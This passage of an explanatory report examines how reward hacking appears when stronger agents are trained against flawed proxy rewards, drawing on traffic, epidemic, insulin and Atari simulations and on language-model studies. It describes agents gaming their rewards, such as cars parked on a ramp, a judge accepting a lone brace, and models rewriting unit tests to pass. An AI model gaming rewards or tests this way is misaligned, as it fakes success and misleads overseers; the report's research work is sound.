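# Testing reward functions by training a more capable agent than planned: network size, action resolution, observation accuracy and training length

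## Why a reward that looks safe with a weak agent may fail with a strong one

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. Its designers can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they score something close to it that they can measure. A program that searches well enough may then find ways to raise the score that nobody wanted. A weak program may behave well only because it can't find them, so testing with one can miss the flaw in the score. Some researchers have therefore kept the score fixed, made the program more capable, and checked whether it did worse at the real goal.

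### Policies, rewards and training

The agent is the program, and its environment is everything it acts on. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it observes. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. A language model also fits this description, with the prompt as its observation and the answer as its action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the goal as a policy with the largest possible expected sum of rewards.

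The true reward, R*, expresses what the designers want. They use it only to evaluate the agent, and some papers call it the "gold" reward. The proxy reward, R, is the measurable score that the agent learns to maximise. Training raises J(π), the expected value of R under policy π, and the designers hope that J*(π), the expected value of R*, will rise too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls the reward signal for language models trained on human preferences "at best a proxy objective".

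A proxy reward is misspecified if it differs from the true reward in a way that an agent could take advantage of. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise test: the proxy fails to rank outputs in the same order as the true reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that fails the intended goal, and each such behaviour is an exploit.

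Many of the experiments use one of two training algorithms. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The agent acts for a while under its current policy, and PPO then makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less probable. A second network, the value function, usually estimates what to expect. PPO also clips its updates, so once an action has become, say, 20% more probable than before, raising its probability further in that round does not improve the training objective.

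*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use a value function. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's credit is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight answers earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful answer's credit is about 2.5. If seven earn 1, each of those gets about 0.35. A rare success therefore changes the policy much more than a common one, even if the answer succeeded by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Both algorithms learn from what the agent has tried.

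KL divergence measures how far a trained policy has moved from its starting policy. For a given prompt, it is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the answers y that the trained policy π produces, where π₀ is the starting policy. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the starting policy produces a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts and the trained policy always produces it, the divergence is at least the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. Designers often subtract β times the divergence from the reward, so this shift must raise the average reward by more than 6.9β to score better than the starting policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent systems omit this penalty.

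### An example with invented numbers

The situation below comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). In a traffic simulator, larger neural networks kept cars from merging, while smaller ones let them in. The numbers below are invented.

Twenty cars each have 1 km to drive. Eighteen are on a highway, and the agent controls the other two, which are waiting to merge. An episode (one run of the simulator) lasts 300 seconds. The designers want short journeys, so the true reward falls as mean journey time rises. They use mean velocity as the proxy because it is easier to measure.

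| The two waiting cars | Highway cars | Mean velocity (proxy) | Mean journey time (true goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both merge | 20 m/s, 50 s | 20 m/s | 50 s |
| One merges, one stays | 20 m/s, 50 s | 19 m/s | 62.5 s |
| Both stay | 25 m/s, 40 s | 22.5 m/s | 66 s |

With both cars held back, mean velocity is (18 × 25 + 2 × 0) / 20 = 22.5 m/s, and mean journey time is (18 × 40 + 2 × 300) / 20 = 66 s. This outcome scores highest on the proxy and lowest on the true reward. A stopped car counts as zero in the velocity average however long it waits, but its journey time keeps growing. In a 600-second episode, mean velocity would still be 22.5 m/s, but mean journey time would be 96 s.

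Suppose a designer tests the proxy with a weak agent. At first the agent merges clumsily and all twenty cars travel at 15 m/s. Once it learns to merge well, they reach 20 m/s and the mean journey time falls from 67 s to 50 s. The designer concludes that mean velocity is a good stand-in for journey time, which is true for every policy this agent visited.

The agent was unlikely to get any further. Holding back only one car lowers the score to 19 m/s. Suppose the agent tries waiting with each car independently in 1% of episodes. It will then hold back exactly one car in about 2% of episodes, and the low scores will teach it to stop waiting. It will hold back both cars in only about one episode in 10,000. In a run of 1,000 episodes, its chance of finding the exploit at least once is about 10%. In 50,000 episodes the chance would be over 99% if the agent kept experimenting at the same rate, though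 the low scores from holding back one car discourage that.

A more capable agent can learn to make the two cars' waits coincide far more often. If each car's observations include the other waiting car, and the network is large enough to use that information, the policy can learn to make one car wait when the other does. Pan and colleagues use the term optimization power for how large a set of policies an agent can effectively search, given its model size, training steps, actions and observations. Each of these four is a capability axis that a tester can raise without changing the reward.

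### How small tests mislead

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) show in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a badly flawed reward can look safe in a test. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second language model judging its answers. In an audit, one judge accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of the problems. Yet the model being trained produced only 5 junk answers of the kinds under study in 76,800 attempts during an ordinary run against that judge, and never learned to exploit it.

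The researchers then fine-tuned the policy on examples that included the junk answers and trained it against the same judge. This time it exploited the judge in all three runs on hard problems. They consider exploitation to have begun at the first of two consecutive evaluations in which the exploit's rate is at least five percentage points above its starting level. Other studies use different thresholds.

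The exploit's exposure had changed, meaning how often the starting policy produces it multiplied by how often the reward accepts it. The experiment planted junk answers in the training data rather than making the agent more capable, so it leaves open whether a stronger model would have found the brace unaided. It does show that a clean run can provide very little evidence about the reward.

Easy tasks can hide a flaw too. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty. The policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems in seven pairs, and only on the easy problems in none. GRPO may explain this, because on a hard problem a junk answer that the judge accepts is often the only success in its group and so receives a lot of credit.

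A short training run can also fail to reveal a flaw in the reward. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect trained a one-billion-parameter model to write stories about a forest, with a hidden bonus in the reward for using a chosen word. The word "forgotten" appeared in 7.81% of stories at the start and in half of them after 11 training steps. "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% at the start and in 47.7% after 100 steps, and its share was still rising. A designer who stopped after 11 steps would have caught the bonus for "forgotten" but very probably missed the one for "Tuesday".

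The choice of model also affects whether a test reveals flaws in a reward. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of deliberately exploitable checker. Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. A tester who used only those models could have mistaken the checkers for sound ones.

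Companies that train large models face this problem in practice. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it did not detect the tendency of its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 to reward hack until late in training. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments (tasks with a means of scoring them) faster than it could vet them, and reward hacks and misconfigurations "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". During a freeze of about a month that began in April, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix, some for exploitable rewards and some for other faults. A companion post, Qi, Wright and colleagues' *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, predicts that reward hacking will only get harder to remove as models get smarter. Rogero (2026) reviews recent evidence for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in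 *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* and finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they hack more often.

### The argument for testing with a stronger agent

In this section, the planned policy is the agent that the designers intend to train and use, and the stronger agent is a more capable one trained to test the reward.

1. The reward contains an exploit: some policy earns more proxy reward than the intended behaviour does, and less true reward.
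2. More optimization power makes training more likely to find that exploit.
3. What the stronger agent finds bears on what the planned policy will do.

Therefore a test with a stronger agent can warn the designers of a failure that a test with a weaker one would miss.

The reward function determines whether an exploit exists, and in a case as simple as the traffic example, this can be worked out by hand. The rest of the report uses experiments to test whether a more capable agent is more likely to find an exploit, and whether finding it matters for the planned policy.

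If a stronger agent can reach every policy that a weaker one can, and others too, the highest J(π) it can reach is at least as high. J*(π) at this new maximum may be higher or lower than before. But training does not always reach the maximum, and a larger set of policies also contains better honest ones. Suppose a very skilled agent could merge both cars so smoothly that all twenty drove at 23 m/s. The mean speed would be higher than the 22.5 m/s achieved by holding the two cars back, and the average journey would take 43 s. In this case, the extra capability would lead the agent away from the exploit.

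A model's ability to find exploits also may not match its inclination to use them. After fine-tuning on examples of exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of a new set when EleutherAI told them to look. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%, even though it is the larger model.

Inferring the planned policy's behaviour from the stronger agent's is the more doubtful step. Pan and colleagues report phase transitions, which are capability thresholds at which behaviour changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply. A planned policy that stays below such a threshold might never do what the stronger agent did. But the developers may later extend the training run or use a larger network, and they would then deploy roughly the agent they had used only as a test.

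A false alarm can also do harm, because a repair can make things worse. Prime Intellect hid a bonus for the word "silver" and then added an open rule against the letter "v", which should have ruled the word out. Instead, the model learned to use "silver" more readily than before. The new rule had made it harder to improve on the honest part of the task, so the hidden bonus was an easier way to gain reward.

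## How the scaling experiment is set up and measured

A scaling experiment trains several agents on the same proxy reward and varies only how capable they are. Pan and colleagues, who presented their study at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022, ran such experiments in four simulated environments. Later experiments on language models follow much the same steps:

1. The researchers write down a proxy reward and a true reward. They train on the proxy, which stays the same throughout, and keep the true reward for scoring.
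2. They choose one capability axis, such as parameter count, and hold the others constant.
3. They train a ladder of agents, each further along the axis than the last.
4. They run each trained agent for a number of episodes and average its proxy reward and its true reward. The averages estimate J(π) and J*(π).
5. They plot both averages against capability.
6. They watch what the agents do.

A proxy reward that rises as the agent is scaled up, while the true reward falls, indicates an exploit. If both rise, the agent used its extra capability to do the task better. If the proxy reward doesn't rise, the experiment has tested very little, because a bigger network that trains badly isn't a stronger agent.

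The scores can't replace the last step. In the invented traffic example, mean journey time was 67 s for a clumsy agent that merged both cars at 15 m/s and 66 s for the policy that held both cars back. The true reward therefore barely distinguishes an agent that can't do the task from one that has found a way around it. The proxy reward differs more (15 m/s against 22.5 m/s), and anyone watching the simulator would see that the second policy leaves two cars parked on the ramp.

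Holding everything else constant is difficult because, for example, a larger network may need a different learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Pan and colleagues therefore took most training settings from earlier work on each environment, but not the learning rate or the network size.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes an experiment of this type. The researchers used one fixed language model to give the reward and trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against it. They scored the results with a separate rating, "Gold Elo", in place of a true reward.

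### Four simulated environments

In the traffic environment, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. It observes the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars just ahead and behind. The designers want short commutes and smooth driving.

The COVID environment simulates an epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas, with five levels of restrictions. Each day the agent sees test results but not the true number of infections, and it can raise, lower or keep the current level. The true reward balances economic, health and political consequences.

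The third environment simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes the agent sees the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, and decides how much insulin to give. The fourth is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the agent flies a plane over a river and scores points by destroying enemies. The agent sees the screen's raw pixels and has 18 possible actions. The true reward is also higher when the plane moves smoothly.

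Pan and colleagues trained the traffic and COVID agents with PPO. They trained the glucose agent with soft actor-critic, which also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. For Riverraid they used IMPALA, in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to one learner. All these methods train an actor (the policy) and a critic (the value function), either as two networks or as two parts of one.

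The experiment varied capability mainly through model size. Varying the width and depth of the networks changed the parameter count by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment. The actor and the critic were always the same size. If only the actor had been enlarged, a weak critic might have limited it, and the experiment would have understated what a large agent can find. Training steps, action resolution and observation accuracy were varied as further checks in some environments.

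### Nine flawed proxies

Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards into three kinds.

- **Misweighting:** the proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. Suppose the true reward is −(commute time) − w × (acceleration), where the second term stands for fuel use. A proxy with a much smaller w is misweighted.
- **Ontological:** the proxy uses a different quantity to express the same idea. Mean velocity in place of commute time is an example, since both are ways to measure congestion.
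- **Scope:** the proxy measures a suitable quantity over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push the congestion onto local streets.

The experiment uses nine proxies across the four environments. The table gives the flaw in each one, whether the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and whether it fell in a phase transition.

| Environment | Kind | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell? | Phase transition? |
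|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Uses velocity instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures velocity only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Misweighting | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| COVID | Ontological | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
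| Riverraid | Misweighting | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Uses health risk instead of monetary cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and four of those falls were phase transitions. It fell for only one of the four misweighted proxies, compared with three of the four ontological ones. Nine cases are too few to conclude that a wrong weight is the safer mistake, and three of the five falls come from one traffic simulator. The categories also overlap, since a proxy that leaves out political cost could equally count as misweighted, with a weight of zero.

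The four proxies without a fall were still misspecified. A "no" in the table covers only the agents that the researchers trained.

### Why a good correlation is little protection

Pan and colleagues tested whether these proxies were simply bad ones that a designer would have rejected after checking whether they tracked the true reward. For a given model size, they took two saved versions of the agent: an early checkpoint from the first 1% of training, and the trained checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. They ran each one for 30 episodes and computed the Pearson correlation between the proxy and true rewards.

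The correlations were mostly positive, and often high, in environments where the agents later exploited the proxy. They were lower for trained checkpoints than for early ones. The only negative correlation came from the merging road with the proxy that used velocity in place of commute time. A designer who checked these correlations early in training would have approved most of the proxies that later failed.

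With thirty episodes, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with anything from about 0.17 to 0.73 at the usual 95% level. More episodes would narrow that range but would not fix the main problem, which is that the check covers only what the current policy does. The check also ignores the level of the true reward. The policy that holds both cars back in the invented example shows this if the highway speed varies a little between episodes. At 24 m/s, the mean velocity is 21.6 m/s and the mean journey takes 67.5 s, compared with 23.4 m/s and 64.6 s at 26 m/s. Higher velocity goes with shorter journeys, so the correlation is positive even though two cars never leave the ramp in any episode.

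This observation became the basis of a later definition of reward hacking. An earlier, much stricter definition, which *Verifier Errors in RLVR* restates, calls a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies, the one with more proxy reward has less true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that, if the agent may use any policy, every proxy is hackable by this standard except in trivial cases or when it is effectively the same as the true reward. A mixture of the best and worst policies is itself a policy, so there are too many pairs for two different rewards to order them all consistently.

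*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead bases its two-part definition on how designers choose a proxy. Designers imagine an ordinary range of behaviour and pick a measure that tracks their goal within it. That behaviour is the base policy, π_b. For traffic, it is a standard model of how people drive.

First, R counts as a proxy for R* only if the two have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that the base policy produces:

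r = E[ (R − J(π_b))/σ × (R* − J*(π_b))/σ* ] > 0

Here σ and σ* are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and J and J* are averages per step. This definition rules out absurd cases, such as an agent trained on −R*. Its results will be terrible, but nobody would say it had hacked a proxy.

Second, reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for R does worse than the base policy on the true reward, J*(π) < J*(π_b).

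In the invented traffic example, we treat each episode as a single action and assume that ordinary drivers produce speeds of 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 m/s equally often. Their journey times range from 67 s to 50 s, with a mean of 57.7 s, and the correlation between velocity and short journeys is above 0.99. The policy that holds both cars back scores 22.5 m/s, but it is reward hacking because its mean journey takes 66 s, longer than the ordinary drivers' mean. The very skilled agent that merges everybody at 23 m/s is not reward hacking, since its journeys take only 43 s.

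A scaling experiment can show a fall in true reward that the newer definition would not count as reward hacking. Suppose a small agent reaches 50 s and a larger one reaches 55 s with a higher proxy reward. Pan and colleagues would record a fall in true reward. Under the newer definition, the larger agent has not hacked the reward, because 55 s still beats ordinary driving. A designer deciding whether to use a larger network needs the comparison between the two agents, while one deciding whether to deploy an agent at all needs the comparison with ordinary driving.

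Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition on the 2022 traffic, COVID and glucose environments, on a language model trained on human preferences, and on a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone led to a true reward far below the base policy's. The figures are medians over five runs, and higher is better.

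| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

These results don't measure how common reward hacking is, since the researchers tuned the training settings partly to make sure it would happen. They also didn't vary the agents' capability. For glucose, they swapped the true and proxy roles from Pan and colleagues' 2022 study. Their true reward is the patient's health risk, and their proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. Pan and colleagues had counted it as a failure when an agent lowered health risk at too great a cost. Both choices are defensible, but a finding that the true reward fell always depends on which reward someone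 chose as the true one.

The same experiments show the risk of running each capability level only once. Under one method meant to keep the traffic agent close to the base policy, the median true reward was a good −1.34 thousand, but the standard deviation over five runs was 22.6 thousand. At least one run must have gone badly wrong while others with identical settings did well. With only one run per network size, this random variation could be mistaken for an effect of capability.

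### When nobody can measure the true reward

Testing a language model that gives medical advice requires a substitute for the true reward, because that reward isn't written in code as it is in a simulator.

Training logs alone are not enough to detect whether an agent is exploiting errors in its reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies rewards from a verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each answer, and assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. Two worlds could have the same verifier, with every accepted answer correct in the first and some accepted answers wrong in the second. The agent would receive the same rewards in both worlds and learn the same things, so the logs of prompts, answers, rewards, probabilities and gradients would have the same distribution. An alarm that uses only those logs would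 therefore go off equally often with and without exploits.

The reward curve can rise in either case. Suppose a verifier accepts 50% of answers early in training and a tenth of those are wrong, so 45% of all answers are correct. Later it accepts 80%, of which half are wrong. The proxy reward has risen by 30 percentage points, but the share of correct answers has fallen to 40%. More generally, Moya and colleagues show that correctness falls whenever the loss from a growing share of wrong answers among those accepted outweighs the gain from more acceptances.

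Their proof covers the worst case, in which a tester has only the logs to judge which accepted answers are right. In practice people know a good deal more than that. For example, anyone who sees a lone opening brace accepted as the solution to a mathematics problem knows that something is wrong. The proof shows that a tester needs this kind of extra information about correctness.

The simplest method is an audit, in which someone checks whether a sample of the accepted answers is correct. If 5% of an agent's accepted answers are exploits, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. If 1% are exploits, the tester needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance. Auditing a series of six agents would therefore take 360 or 1,800 careful judgements.

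When a task has a definite answer, a hidden checker can score the policy's answers automatically. Lyu and colleagues trained a policy on the verdicts of a language-model judge. They also used a fixed rule to compare the policy's final boxed answer with the known solution, but never used the result as a reward. A blind audit by hand agreed with the rule on 195 of 200 answers, and the other five were correct but not boxed. Every ten training steps, they collected 200 answers and counted those that fitted a known junk pattern, were wrong by the hidden rule and passed the judge. Their five-point threshold for exploitation therefore corresponds to ten extra answers.

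Open-ended tasks have no such rule, so researchers often use stronger judges. In Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues' *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each medical or science question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. During training, one language model marks answers against the rubric, and its marks are the proxy reward. A panel of three frontier models from different companies marks the same answers against the same rubric, but only for evaluation. The researchers ran the experiment with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

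Their measure of exploitation is the share, by rubric weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it now but did not 25 steps earlier. If even one panel member accepts a criterion, it does not count as exploitation, so the measure probably understates the problem. Panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 against human graders on macro-F1, a scale to 100 that penalises both missed and false credits. Human graders agree with one another about as well on similar tasks.

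But the panel uses the same rubric as the training judge, so it can't detect flaws in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this with judges who had no rubric. Even when the model had been trained with a strong judge, judges with the rubric preferred it to the version from before training, while judges without the rubric preferred the earlier version. The answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

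With enough optimisation, an agent may also learn to exploit the stand-in for the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward for their language model, but did not train a policy on it because they had found that enough optimisation could hack it too. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* gives a similar caution about its Gold Elo, which measures quality using another learned model. In a scaling experiment, the most capable agents are the most likely to exploit the stand-in as well as the proxy. Their "true" reward would then appear to rise, and the tester would miss the exploit.

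Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, collected ten answers per question, and compared the probabilities the same policy gives those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In each of the four main training runs, the measure's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other, but the training judge's reward kept rising until the end or close to it. Moya and colleagues' argument implies that no such measure can work for every task. This one seems to have worked because the policy could already interpret the rubric fairly well, and it would probably fail with a policy that misinterprets the rubric in the same way as the judge.

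A tester can also work out how bad the true reward could possibly be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and take the worst. Let p be the new policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations. Let χ² measure how far the situations and actions it produces differ from the base policy's: it is the average, over what the new policy does, of how many times more often it does so than the base policy, minus one. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

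r·p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

With r = 0.9 and p = 2, a policy that stays fairly close to the base policy (χ² = 5) is guaranteed to gain at least 1.36. If it moves much further away (χ² = 104), the bound falls to −2.56, so it no longer guarantees a gain. If the policy does anything that the base policy never does, the bound doesn't apply. One would expect the worst exploits among such actions, since human drivers hardly ever stop for good on a ramp. The tester also has to guess r or estimate it from some measurement of the true reward.

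### Polynomaly and later detectors

Pan and colleagues proposed using anomaly detection when the true reward is unavailable. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, gives a detector a set of unknown policies and a trusted policy that humans have judged acceptable, though not the best possible. The detector must classify each unknown policy as acceptable or problematic without seeing its true reward. They chose small or medium-sized networks as the trusted policies because these had done reasonably well without exploiting the proxy.

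The benchmark has five tasks, four from traffic and one from COVID. The baseline detectors run the trusted and the unknown policy and compare the probabilities each assigns to its possible actions. They measure the difference at every step with the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, both of which are zero for identical distributions and largest for distributions with no overlap. They then take either the mean or the range (largest minus smallest) of these values over the steps, and treat a policy far from the trusted one as suspicious.

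The score is the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%. The results ran from about 45% to 89%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, so a designer without the true reward could not tell which detector to trust. On the COVID task, the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence scored about 45%. The range of the Hellinger distance scored about 88% on that task but only about 57% on the traffic task with the scope error.

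Even these figures are uncertain. Each task contains only 10 to 23 policies. If ten policies split into seven acceptable and three problematic, there are 21 pairs to rank, and each wrongly ranked pair lowers the score by nearly five percentage points. One problematic policy that looks normal could lower the score by a third. A single author labeled the policies by comparing their true rewards, and the benchmark leaves out those the author found ambiguous, which are presumably the hardest.

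A deeper problem with comparing actions is that it can miss small differences that add up over time. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from the glucose environment, where a policy differs from the base policy only in being a little more likely to give slightly less insulin. The two look almost the same at any one step, but the patient's glucose eventually ends up far outside the healthy range. A detector that compared the situations the policies reach would detect this much more easily. Measuring distance from the trusted policy can also cause false alarms, because a policy that has found a better legitimate solution will be far from it too.

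When the agent is a language model, a detector can read a transcript of what it did. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined 11 public datasets of reward hacking and asked six off-the-shelf language models to judge 5,021 transcripts from six of those datasets. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.962 and the weakest 0.817. RH-Detect is a much larger test than Polynomaly but easier in some respects, because a transcript often openly shows the exploit, such as the agent rewriting a unit test so that it always passes.

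The four strongest models with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets in which agents use tools over many turns than on the other datasets, mostly because they missed more of the exploits. Quan and colleagues caution that these datasets also differ in length, task and labelling, so the cause is uncertain. They also left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens (word fragments), which excludes the longest work that agents do.

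## Larger networks in traffic, epidemic, insulin and game simulations

In the traffic, COVID and glucose environments, Pan and colleagues found some proxy rewards on which larger networks scored higher while earning less true reward. In the game Riverraid, larger networks earned more of both. The policies' behaviour explains much of this difference, and also gives reason to ask whether every harmful case counts as reward hacking.

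### What the small and large policies did

On the merging road, the proxy is mean velocity, but the designers want short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other vehicles slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp instead. As in the invented example, mean velocity rose, but the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

Mean velocity was a realistic choice. Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues used it to score learning methods on merging tasks in *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning in Mixed Autonomy Traffic*. They reported 7.4 m/s for simulated human drivers, and between 11.1 and 17.3 m/s when some of the cars drove themselves. The gains are large, but mean velocity doesn't measure whether every car reached its destination.

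In the COVID environment, the proxy reward leaves out political cost. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the proxy reward rose. Pan and colleagues treat the early restrictions as politically costly because people may not accept them before there are clear signs of infection.

Under the simulator's original reward, an agent can score higher by acting early. Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, deducted 0.1 for each day at the strictest level of restrictions and 0.4 for each day on which the number of critical patients was twice the hospital's capacity. Ten days of the strictest restrictions therefore lose 1 point, which is less than the 1.2 points lost over three days at twice capacity (ignoring a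 small penalty for changing the level). The agent sees infections late and only through imperfect tests, so a policy that can anticipate a wave has an advantage over one that waits for the hospital to fill.

For glucose control, the proxy is the patient's health risk and the true reward is the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks gave more insulin, which lowered the risk but raised the cost, because the extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for dangerously low glucose at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At these prices, a policy that gave ten extra units a day would spend another $1,168 a year, so it would have to prevent about 0.87 visits a year to break even.

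### Riverraid and the other harmless proxies

One of the Riverraid proxies rewards what Pan and colleagues call a "pacifist run". The plane earns reward for staying alive and loses some for shooting, while the true reward is the game score. The larger networks generally steered better. They shot less and survived much longer, and they collected points by passing checkpoints, so the proxy didn't ruin the score even though destroying enemies also earns points.

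Some Riverraid agents also exploited a simulator bug that let them halt the plane at the start of the level while the game went on, so they stayed alive without shooting or making progress. This is much like parking a car on a ramp. Both rewards generally rose with network size, so a tester who looked only at that trend would have missed the bug.

The other three harmless proxies all give too little weight to something that the designers care about: acceleration in traffic, health in the COVID environment and smooth movement in Riverraid. A short calculation shows why a wrong weight may do limited damage. Suppose the designers want to minimise T + wA, where T is commute time and A is acceleration, and the proxy uses a smaller weight v. Call the results of the best policy for the proxy T₁ and A₁, and those of the best policy for the designers T₀ and A₀. Because no policy does better on the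 proxy than the first one,

T₁ + vA₁ ≤ T₀ + vA₀

It follows that the loss on the designers' own measure has a limit:

(T₁ + wA₁) − (T₀ + wA₀) ≤ (w − v)(A₁ − A₀)

The loss can't exceed the error in the weight times the extra acceleration. If the correct weight is w, the proxy uses half of it, and the policy accelerates by 10 units more than the ideal policy, the loss is at most 5w. The extra acceleration is probably small in practice, since traffic that keeps stopping and starting is also slow.

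A wrong weight can still do harm. The proxy that penalises lane changes too little led to a fall in true reward, and cars can change lanes many times. If v is zero, as with the missing political cost, the error is the whole weight. The bound also applies only to a policy that is fully optimised for the proxy, and it doesn't cover a proxy that replaces one quantity with another, such as commute time with mean velocity.

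The shooting penalty doesn't fit this calculation. It was harmless simply because better flying also raised the game score. In all four harmless cases, the skill that the larger networks gained may also have served the goal that the proxy left out. This is easier to see after the experiment than before it, since few designers would have predicted that penalizing shooting would be safe in a shooting game.

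### Exploits or missing objectives

The parked cars are clearly an exploit. People care about traffic speed because they want to arrive, and here the speed rose while some of them never arrived. The COVID and glucose results are harder to classify. The agents did make intensive care less busy and lower the patient's risk, which is what the proxies were meant to measure, but at the expense of something the proxies left out.

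The history of the two environments strengthens this doubt. Kompella and colleagues rewarded their agent for avoiding hospital overload and unnecessary restrictions, with no term for political cost. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020), Fox, Lee and colleagues rewarded the original glucose controller for low health risk, with no term for monetary cost. Their controller had a median risk score of 4.24 across 30 simulated patients, compared with 8.34 for standard controllers. In both cases, the supposedly flawed proxy is close to what the original designers wanted, and the 2022 study added the costs that made the larger networks look worse.

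The true reward for glucose may also be a poor goal. If it counts only the cost of insulin and of emergency visits for low glucose, an agent can reduce both by withholding insulin, because too much insulin causes low glucose. The harm from high glucose would not be counted. When Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the true and proxy rewards and trained agents to minimise cost, the patient's health suffered, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports the same result. The larger networks in the 2022 study were therefore moving away from a goal that would probably leave the patient undertreated if an agent pursued it fully.

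Fox and colleagues had to guard against a clear exploit in the same simulator. Their reward is always negative, and an episode ends when the patient's glucose reaches an extreme level. An agent could therefore have increased its total reward by quickly driving glucose to a life-threatening level. To prevent this, they added a penalty of 100,000 for reaching such a level.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a later paper that uses the COVID environment, reports that a policy trained on the proxy keeps the lockdown level high even when infections are low, which is harder to defend than restricting early. In the version that Liu and colleagues used, the proxy gives infections a weight of 10 and restrictions a weight of 0.1. The two terms may be on different scales, but with weights this far apart the agent probably has little reason to lift a lockdown. The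 true reward adds political cost with a weight of 10.

The two problems need different repairs. If the reward leaves out a penalty, adding it may be enough. If the agent defeats the purpose of the measure, as the parked cars do, the designer needs a different measure. A stronger agent can expose both problems, so the COVID and glucose results are still useful to a tester. But they are weaker evidence that larger networks find loopholes, so that claim rests mostly on results from one traffic simulator.

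### Whether a larger network is a more capable agent

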